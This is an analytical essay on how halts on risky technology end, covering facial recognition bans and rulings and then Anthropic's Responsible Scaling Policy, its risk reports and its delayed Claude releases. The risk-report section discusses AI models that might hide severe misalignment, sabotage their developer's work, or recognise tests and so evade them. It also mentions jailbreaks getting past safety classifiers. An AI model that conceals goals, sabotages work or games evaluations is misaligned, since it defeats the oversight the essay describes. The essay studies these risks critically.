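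Commissioner Betty Rosa prohibited facial recognition in New York's public, private and charter schools on 27 September 2023, almost 15 months after the earliest date the halt could have ended. Her order (New York State Education Department, 2023) required schools that had bought such systems with certain state funds to stop using them and to certify that they had stopped. Schools could decide locally whether to use other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers, provided that they considered privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views.

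The commissioner weighed benefit against risk, so a supplier couldn't have known in advance what accuracy would be enough. Even a perfectly accurate system might have been rejected, because one of the concerns was that children would grow used to surveillance at school. But the process worked as the legislature had designed it. The halt stayed in place while the decision was pending, and the commissioner had the evidence before deciding and treated facial recognition differently from less worrying technologies. The ban has no expiry date and appears to still be in force.

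### South Wales Police after the Bridges ruling

South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in 2017. Cameras scan a street or the approach to an event, and software compares each passing face with a watchlist. UK Police Law Blog's *Let's face it* describes a system that could match 50 faces a second against up to 800 wanted people. When Cardiff hosted the Champions League football final in June 2017, about 92% of the system's 2,470 alerts were false positives.

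Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, sued South Wales Police over two deployments of facial recognition, one in a shopping street and one at a protest. On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of the system had been unlawful. Tomlinson (2020), in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, calls this the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

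The main defect was that individual officers had too much discretion. The rules didn't make clear who might go on a watchlist or how the police should choose a location, which the Court of Appeal called the "who question" and the "where question". The court accepted that a force's published policies could count as law for this purpose, but they had to limit what officers could do. The national guidance didn't specify what such policies should contain on either question.

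The force had also failed to properly assess the effects on data protection, partly because it had wrongly assumed that its use of the system was lawful. Finally, it had not complied with the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups. The court found that the force had never properly checked the software for bias, but did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer kept its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not excuse the force from finding out for itself. As with an FDA clinical hold, missing information was enough to count against the user.

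The force could fix all of these defects without giving up live facial recognition. The court rejected Bridges's argument that the two deployments had interfered disproportionately with his privacy. It also stressed the value of one existing safeguard, the almost immediate deletion of data on people who didn't match the watchlist. The force's chief constable said the force could work with the ruling, and did not appeal.

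Police in England and Wales then addressed the defects one at a time. In March 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, published national guidance on who could go on a watchlist and where forces could deploy the cameras. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software for accuracy and bias.

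The laboratory published its results in the spring of 2023. About 400 volunteers had walked past the cameras among members of the public. At the recommended threshold, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. With 10,000 people on the watchlist, it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000, and with 1,000 people, about one in 60,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups or between men and women at that threshold, but at lower thresholds the system wrongly flagged Black people significantly more often.

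This system's 89% true positive rate would have failed Virginia's 98% requirement if the same measurement had applied. Yet it would produce about eight false alerts in the stadium with 50,000 visitors using the larger watchlist, and perhaps one using the smaller, far fewer than two of the systems in the table. The laboratory's test was also closer to real use, because people walk past street cameras without posing. But the police control the threshold, which weakens the test as a safeguard, because the finding about bias holds only while they keep to the recommended setting.

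South Wales Police resumed regular use of facial recognition that spring and still uses it. No court or regulator had to approve this. The force itself decided that it had corrected the defects, and anyone who disagreed would have had to sue again.

It is hard to say how much of the gap of more than two years was due to the ruling, because the pandemic emptied streets and stadiums for much of 2020 and 2021 and would have reduced deployments anyway. The content of the guidance and the test is stronger evidence of the ruling's effect, since it matches the defects the court had named. The legal basis is still unsettled because no Act of Parliament deals specifically with police use of facial recognition. In December 2025 the British government opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework.

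### Amazon's halt on its own product

On 10 June 2020, during the protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd, Amazon announced a voluntary one-year ban on American police using Rekognition, its facial recognition service. It exempted organisations that used the service to find missing children and victims of trafficking. Amazon said it hoped the year would give Congress time to pass appropriate rules.

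Amazon's one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition relied on Congress to set safeguards. Amazon did not promise to make the software more accurate or test it for bias, and it did not specify which rules would be adequate. If Congress had done nothing and Amazon had stayed silent, police could have resumed using Rekognition after a year with no new safeguards.

Police use of Rekognition deserved scrutiny. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used the software to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon objected that the group had used the default threshold of 80%, when the company recommended 99% for police work. But a sheriff's office in Oregon, the best-known police customer, told Gizmodo in 2019 that it didn't set a threshold. Amazon could have made 99% compulsory for police, which would have been a more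 specific safeguard than waiting for Congress.

In May 2021, a few weeks before the halt would have lapsed, Amazon extended it "until further notice". Congress had not passed a law on police use of facial recognition, and still has not. The halt would originally have ended automatically after a year, but now it lasts until Amazon decides to end it. The company has not published a standard for ending the halt, and it alone still certifies whether safeguards are adequate.

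The halt took the product away from existing customers such as the Oregon sheriff's office, but its wider effect was probably small because police could turn to other suppliers. One was Clearview AI, whose algorithm was on Virginia's approved list in 2025. The halt was also narrower than the headlines suggested. Amazon's later service terms describe a moratorium on police departments using face comparison in criminal investigations, with an exception for missing persons. In January 2024, a US Justice Department inventory showed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition to find images containing nudity, weapons and other details. That work might not involve comparing faces, so it could be compatible with the halt.

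### Which halts ended because safeguards improved

| Halt | Who could end it | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2021 | Legislature | Permission from 2022 to 2026, then the ban again | Political change, then an expiry date |
| New York schools, 2020 | Education commissioner | Ban since 2023 | Study of risks and benefits |
| South Wales Police, 2020 | The force, subject to the courts | Regular use since 2023 | New guidance and independent testing |
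| Amazon, 2020 | Amazon | Extended indefinitely | No federal law |

South Wales is the only one of the four where use resumed after someone had tested the safeguards. Virginia is a partial case, because the legislature added real restrictions when it lifted the ban but relied on accuracy results that suppliers could already produce. The court's reasoning probably explains much of the difference. Users can correct the specific defects that a ruling lists, but when a ban ends whenever legislators vote to end it, suppliers have more reason to lobby than to run tests.

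A fixed period has the same problem if it is the only condition. It protects people while it lasts, but it doesn't make the next system more accurate. According to the Federation of American Scientists, US regulators barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, with more false positives in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

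### A judge for each use in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, avoids a single decision about when to lift a halt by requiring a separate decision for each use. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, unless this is strictly necessary for one of the following:

- Searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people.
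- Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
- Finding or identifying a suspect in a listed serious crime, such as murder or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

These exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law to allow them. The police may look only for specific people, and must first assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A court or an independent administrative authority must also authorise the use in advance, based on objective evidence that it is necessary and proportionate. The authorisation covers the time, the place and the people involved, and the last two are close to the "where" and "who" questions in the Bridges ruling. A police force would be unlikely to get permission to scan a Cardiff shopping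 street for 800 people wanted for many different offences.

In an urgent case the police may start without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. But the Act sets no deadline for the judge's answer, so the search can continue while the request is pending.

The article on live identification sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum rate of false matches. A judge could consider error rates when deciding whether a search is proportionate, but the police would have to supply them, and two judges might accept different rates. The Act does forbid basing a decision that legally harms a person solely on the system's output, so an officer needs other evidence before making an arrest.

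The rules are weaker for searches of recorded footage. Police can request authorisation up to 48 hours after starting such a search, and they need none for the initial identification of a suspect if they have objective facts linked to the offence. It therefore matters whether a search counts as live or recorded. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended them, a minor offence that is not on the Act's list of serious crimes. Critics argued that this broke the ban on live identification, but a government can argue that the ban doesn't apply if officers photograph a crowd and run the search later.

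## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, like Amazon, certifies its own safeguards. Amazon never published a standard for ending its halt on police use of Rekognition, but Anthropic has described what its safeguards must achieve in nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 to July 2026. The policy covers catastrophic risks, which the first version defined as large-scale devastation caused directly by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

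Until February 2026 the policy committed Anthropic to stop if its safeguards weren't ready. Since then it has mainly committed the company to publish its reasoning about the risks.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) modelled the first version of the policy loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for work with dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, matched a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. The company placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities but no significant risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it scored 50% on a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

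ASL-3 security measures had to be in place before Anthropic trained such a model, because someone who stole the weights could misuse them even if Anthropic never released the model. The deployment measures had to be in place before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff.

Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model just missed the trigger at one test, its effective compute could increase at most fourfold before the next, so it would still be below the danger level.

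If a test triggered and the security measures weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training. It could resume once the measures were in place, or if further analysis showed the test had been too cautious. The company also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. It added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. Anthropic might loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent catastrophe, and after consulting governments.

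### What ASL-3 required

After a year, Anthropic reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed the tests in one domain to provide the sixfold buffer. It judged that the lapses had posed at most minimal risk. Version 2.0, from October 2024, extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the numerical buffer, so two of the lapses would no longer have broken the rules. Anthropic had a reasonable argument for dropping the buffer, because nobody could predict a model's abilities precisely enough to measure one.

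Version 2.0 also put the burden of proof more clearly on Anthropic, which had to make a case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold rather than rely on fixed tests. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, so missing evidence was enough to bring in the stricter rules, as with a clinical hold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains the last full account of the ASL-3 standards. Both applied to any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the deployment standard, Anthropic had to:

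- Make a compelling case that it had identified the main ways to misuse the model.
- Build several layers of defence, so that one layer could catch what another missed.
- Show through red-teaming that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently get dangerous help.
- Show that it would find and fix jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past the safeguards, before they meaningfully added to the danger.
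- Decide in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted risk, and review it regularly.
- Set criteria for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards, with other controls that provided equivalent assurance.
- Document how the model would meet these criteria on other companies' systems.

The security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. The standard covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking, but not states that specifically targeted Anthropic. The company had to map the threats, follow established security frameworks, plan audits that included independent testing, and cover any outside systems that held the model. It expected about 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security.

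An outsider could check some of this, such as the number of security staff. The central deployment criterion was much harder to check because a footnote left open how long red-teaming should last, how much access testers should have, and what result would count as a pass. In 2023 Anthropic had expected at least many dozens of hours of expert testing per topic. It now argued that the right pass mark depended on other defences, including how quickly it could respond to a jailbreak. That makes sense, since a jailbreak that works for an hour does less harm than one that works for a month, but it left the pass mark to Anthropic's judgement.

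To end the halt, staff had to write a Safeguards Report arguing that the safeguards met the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decided whether to approve them. Before going ahead, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body with a role in Anthropic's governance. They had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

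If the safeguards fell short, Anthropic could use quicker interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. Otherwise it would have to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of comparable or stronger models until they were secure. The company expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely.

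### A narrower security standard, days before its first use

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 standards.

Version 2.2 mainly changed the footnote on theft by employees. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard. The new one excluded all state-compromised insiders, and also "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard still covered employees without such access, who are the least able to steal the weights.

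Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. The first was that the danger at this threshold came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. The second was that fairly few employees could steal a model. The second reason is weak, because one employee could publish the weights for everyone. Outsiders can't tell from the policy whether the safeguards for Opus 4 would have met the earlier standard, so they also can't tell whether that standard would have delayed the release.

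In March 2025, version 2.1 of the policy dropped the 2023 promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. When Opus 4 later came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

### Version 3 and the end of the unilateral pause

The thresholds for AI research soon became hard to apply. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, version 2.2 required ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling it out confidently was getting harder and took more subjective judgement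 than the company would like.

The current text appears to be Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. It attributes the change to a collective action problem. Overall risk depends on every developer, so if one company pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace. The company that paused also can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

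The company also found its lists of required controls too rigid for future models whose abilities it could not predict. The new policy instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make. It separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
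| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded teams, with much stronger security |
| Having enough access and ability for sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the models won't carry out such sabotage |
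| Automating or dramatically accelerating the work of top research teams | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, better red-teaming and externally reviewed reports | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious insiders (including the chief executive) and the models' own goals |

Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations in the last column "unilaterally". It expects to meet those for known weapons and for sabotage but does not guarantee that it will. The first column still has no threshold for cyberattacks.

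The company's own plans come largely from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in February 2026 the company aimed to find at least as many serious ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. It built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it had run against its biological weapons filters from April to September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was fairly specific and had a deadline, but missing it would not have stopped a release.

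An appendix to version 3.4 contains what remains of the conditional halt. Anthropic will delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which is one that it concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
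- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained. It must then at least match their overall reduction of risk.

Neither commitment applies if two competitors are about to build highly capable models and one of them is careless, although this may be the most dangerous case. They also don't require a halt if Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are, whereas under version 2.2, uncertainty about a model's abilities triggered the safeguards.

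### Who decides, and what a reviewer can do

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report on its released models and on any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research. The company's experts write the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting development and deployment plans.

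The chief executive and the officer must share the decision promptly with the board and the Trust, but neither body has to approve it unless Anthropic's case depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. In that case, both bodies must approve the report, and Anthropic must explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to excuse a decision by saying that a rival would have done the same anyway, although the chief executive and the officer presumably make the initial judgment about how much their case depends on that argument.

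Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

Unless the Trust requests one, Anthropic must arrange an external review only if a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that a reasonable outside researcher couldn't judge the conclusions. In other cases, the company describes external review as a practice it is working towards. In a full review, the reviewers see everything Anthropic can legally share. They must have no financial interest in the company, and they have 30 days to comment publicly on its reasoning, conclusions and redactions. They can't block a release or require new safeguards.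 They receive the report at about the same time as the board and the Trust, usually after the chief executive and the officer have approved it.

Anthropic has commissioned reviews that the policy did not require, on varying terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but did neither. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's but does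 not let them check the argument themselves.

A critical review can still affect what the company publishes. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The conclusion may still have been correct. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review, the second reflecting changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

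Anthropic's employees are another check. At least 200 of them must receive the full risk report, staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. An outside firm must check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound.

### The argument in the August 2026 risk report

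The second risk report came out on 14 August 2026 and runs to 186 pages. Its section on misalignment asks whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work or cause a catastrophe in some other way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds the answer from eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to cause harm unnoticed.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about has low expected harm.
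3. It is very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that runs through all its behaviour and that nobody has detected.
4. Undetected severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts has low expected harm.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from undetected misalignment limited to certain contexts.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from undetected misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour.
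7. Anthropic has considered the important ways in which harm could happen.
8. There is little risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned.

The argument depends heavily on the third claim, because the sixth offers only modest protection if the third is wrong. Anthropic supports the third claim with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It judges severe hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each kind of evidence alone, and "very unlikely" based on all four together.

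That step works only if the kinds of evidence don't fail for the same reason. Two checks that each miss a badly misaligned model 30% of the time will both miss it 9% of the time if they fail independently. If both fail because the model recognises that it is being tested, they will still miss it 30% of the time, so the second check adds nothing. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its argument, because its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also included Claude's review of the assessment, which might catch mistakes in the reasoning but is poor evidence for the third claim, since a model with hidden goals would have a reason to approve.

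The verbal probabilities are also imprecise. If "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe means 60%, the chance of a catastrophe from this kind of misalignment is at most 0.8%. If they mean 5% and 50%, which fit the words about as well, it is at most 2.5%. Anthropic describes the overall risk as low, but a regulator with a numerical limit couldn't tell from that word whether the models met it.

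According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in its previous report. The new rating is higher, but it didn't trigger anything, because the policy sets no level of risk at which Anthropic must stop. The company has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and that comparison is now its standard for adequacy.

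The blog post also reports that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. Anthropic then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. The classifiers are part of the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic had itself certified. The disclosure is a point in favour of risk reports, which must cover important cases where safeguards differed from what Anthropic had previously described.

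In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's estimates of both the total risk and its own contribution. But at several points the company had essentially conceded his objections without changing its conclusions. This is a common danger with written safety arguments. A long list of limitations can look rigorous even if none of them affects the result, particularly when the company making the argument also decides whether it succeeds.

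### A threshold met in November 2026

The threshold for automated AI research is crossed if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is a plausible major cause, and even faster progress is likely to follow.

Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, progress normally amounts to a ninefold increase in a year, because computing power triples and methods use it three times as efficiently. Doubling that pace therefore requires an 81-fold increase in a year (9 × 9), rather than an eighteenfold one.

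In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the pace of progress must be double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help. For example, if AI tools keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed to half its old rate, the pace is double what it would have been, but the threshold isn't met because progress is no faster than before.

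The August risk report put the acceleration just below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an implied factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's later estimate for October was also about two, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3, so Anthropic could defend an answer either above or below two.

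Anthropic changed its answer in just over two weeks, in filings for its planned share sale. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

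Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. The policy allows Anthropic to rely on an expected doubling, which is sensible because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. But the filing doesn't identify the future models or the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects, and the company's forecasts for future models were among the evidence METR couldn't publish. Two days after the filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

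Meeting the threshold required surprisingly little under version 3.4:

- Anthropic's plans for this threshold applied, including logs of all critical AI development and systematic alignment tests. But the policy describes them as an overview of existing plans, and many were roadmap goals.
- The next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, has to discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the threshold and is meeting its recommendations for the industry.
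- An external review becomes compulsory only if a heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model. Anthropic had not concluded that Mythos 5.2 was one.
- If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than those it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.
- A delay would be compulsory only under the commitments about competitors. Those cover highly capable models that Anthropic will develop "imminently", but also require the evidence about competitors.

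Version 2.2 would have been much stricter. A model that crossed the policy's threshold for dramatically accelerating AI progress would have needed, at a minimum, security that could stop state-level attackers from stealing it, and probably a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misalignment. If the company couldn't meet these requirements, it would have had to restrict deployment and further training.

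The November determination therefore supports part of Anthropic's case for the new policy. The company had said the old thresholds gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one, because the consequences were so burdensome. Once the policy no longer required a pause, Anthropic reported an unwelcome result about a threshold that was very hard to measure. It also had a legal reason to be candid, since companies can be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus.

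### Whether a company can bind itself

Critics object that a condition does little to restrain a company that can rewrite it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A companion piece of the same title reports that some observers now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

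Anthropic can reply that it followed the rules for changing the policy, since every version since 2023 has allowed the board to amend it after consulting the Trust, and the company published the changes. But the first version led readers to expect mostly small updates, with a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency. By version 2.2 the exception was wider, and Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a capability threshold without equivalent measures and seriously endangered the world. Anthropic replaced the promise before it needed this exception, by its own account to prepare for a collective action problem that had not yet arisen.

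The timing of these changes also supports the critics' case. Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before first applying it, and dropped the pause two weeks after saying it was struggling to rule out a research threshold. This could be innocent, since people usually find the faults in a rule when they have to apply it. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer apply the policy and also propose changes to it, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a rule was changed because it was faulty or because it was inconvenient. A drug company may find the FDA's demands just as impractical, but it has to persuade the agency to change them.

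*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the new version on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the original strategy never depended on ironclad commitments. Its author hoped that companies' voluntary practices would become a minimum for regulation if there was political support, and might be the best available protection if there wasn't. This partly worked. Williams and Freund note that such policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. That influence is also a reason to worry about version 3, because lawmakers could now copy a weaker policy.

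The strongest argument for Anthropic's position is that a unilateral promise to pause might do little good if less careful companies took the lead. But this doesn't explain why the company should certify itself. Anthropic thinks its recommendations would probably work best if third parties judged whether developers' safety arguments were adequate.

Anthropic's financial interests make that more important. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. The people who decide whether the risks of automated research are acceptable are therefore also responsible for a business plan that depends on that research.

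Since April 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause even when none of its commitments requires it to. On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy sets no standard that safeguards must meet before releases resume after a voluntary pause like this.

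## The Claude releases that Anthropic delayed or restricted

Before the pause of November 2026, Anthropic had held back one Claude model, postponed another to test it, and kept a third from the general public. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the company, and often from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced a launch date for any of these models, so claims that a launch was delayed usually depend on the company's word.

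### The first Claude

In March 2025, Amodei described the earliest delay at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Anthropic had a version of Claude shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but held it back for "roughly six months". Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, half a year before it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, so no written rule required the delay.

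Amodei gave two reasons for the delay. The company wasn't sure how safe such a new technology was, and it didn't want to start a race. Only the first reason is about safeguards. No improvement to Claude could have addressed the second, which mostly stopped applying once ChatGPT had started the race. Amodei didn't describe any test that Claude had to pass before its release.

Amodei said the delay had commercial consequences, because Anthropic could arguably have had ChatGPT's success. But nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how popular a chatbot would be, so the commercial loss probably looked much smaller at the time than it did in 2025. Anthropic was also a young company without a product, and it may not have had the computing capacity or staff to serve the public. Amodei told the story in answer to a question about cynics who regard the company's mission as marketing, which gave him a reason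 to emphasise the safety motive. The delay is plausible, but there is no independent evidence of its length or main cause.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a week of extra tests

The next delay involved Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to a 2025 Bloomberg Businessweek profile of Amodei, senior members of Anthropic's safety team messaged him in mid-February of that year, days before the model's planned release. They were worried that it could help people create biological weapons if it didn't have the right safeguards.

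The company's red team, which looks for dangerous abilities, was at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California. The team tested the model in a hotel room with biosecurity experts from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, and Amodei joined by video. Staff offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours, which would have kept the release on schedule. Amodei told them they wouldn't do a good job that way and should take longer. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared.

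Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Anthropic released the model "a little later than expected", and Amodei called the brief delay "painful". Neither gives the original date. The model came out on 24 February, probably less than a week late, since the launch was only days away when the tests began and they took almost a week.

The policy in force at the time put the burden of proof on Anthropic, so the company had to answer the safety team's question before it could release the model without the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Amodei insisted on more thorough tests than the staff had offered. Those tests suggested that the stricter rules didn't apply, so the delay ended and the model's safeguards stayed as they were.

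Commercial timing is a poor explanation for the delay because it favoured an early release. Competitors were rushing out their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. Public positioning is harder to dismiss. The profile mentions sceptics who suspect that AI companies talk about danger to make their products seem more powerful, and a story about a model that might have helped terrorists makes the model seem both dangerous and powerful. But Anthropic gained nothing from that story in February, because the public didn't know about the delay.

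### Claude Opus 4 and an unproven danger

Three months later, Anthropic could not rule out the danger in Claude Opus 4, so its policy required ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under the baseline ASL-2 protections. Opus 4 went on general release on 22 May 2025.

Amodei had explained the concern in March, estimating that tens of thousands of people could carry out highly destructive biological attacks and that an unguarded model at this level might raise the number to tens of millions. Obsolete quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying the company's modelling suggested people might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

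Anthropic released the model but withheld certain answers. The most visible new safeguard was a set of "constitutional classifiers", which TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* describes as additional AI systems that scan for dangerous material. They were one of several layers of defence.

Anthropic's evidence was a report on the new safeguards, which described large-scale attacks by human testers, automated tests, a bug bounty, and trials of how quickly the company could respond to a new jailbreak. The human testers had attacked earlier versions of the classifiers, so their results are weaker evidence about the version that protected Opus 4, which had its own automated tests and red-teaming before release. An appendix gave preliminary results on how much a recently discovered jailbreak would help someone trying to do harm. Anthropic deserves credit for including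 these results, but they also show that testers were still finding ways through shortly before the company judged its safeguards sufficient.

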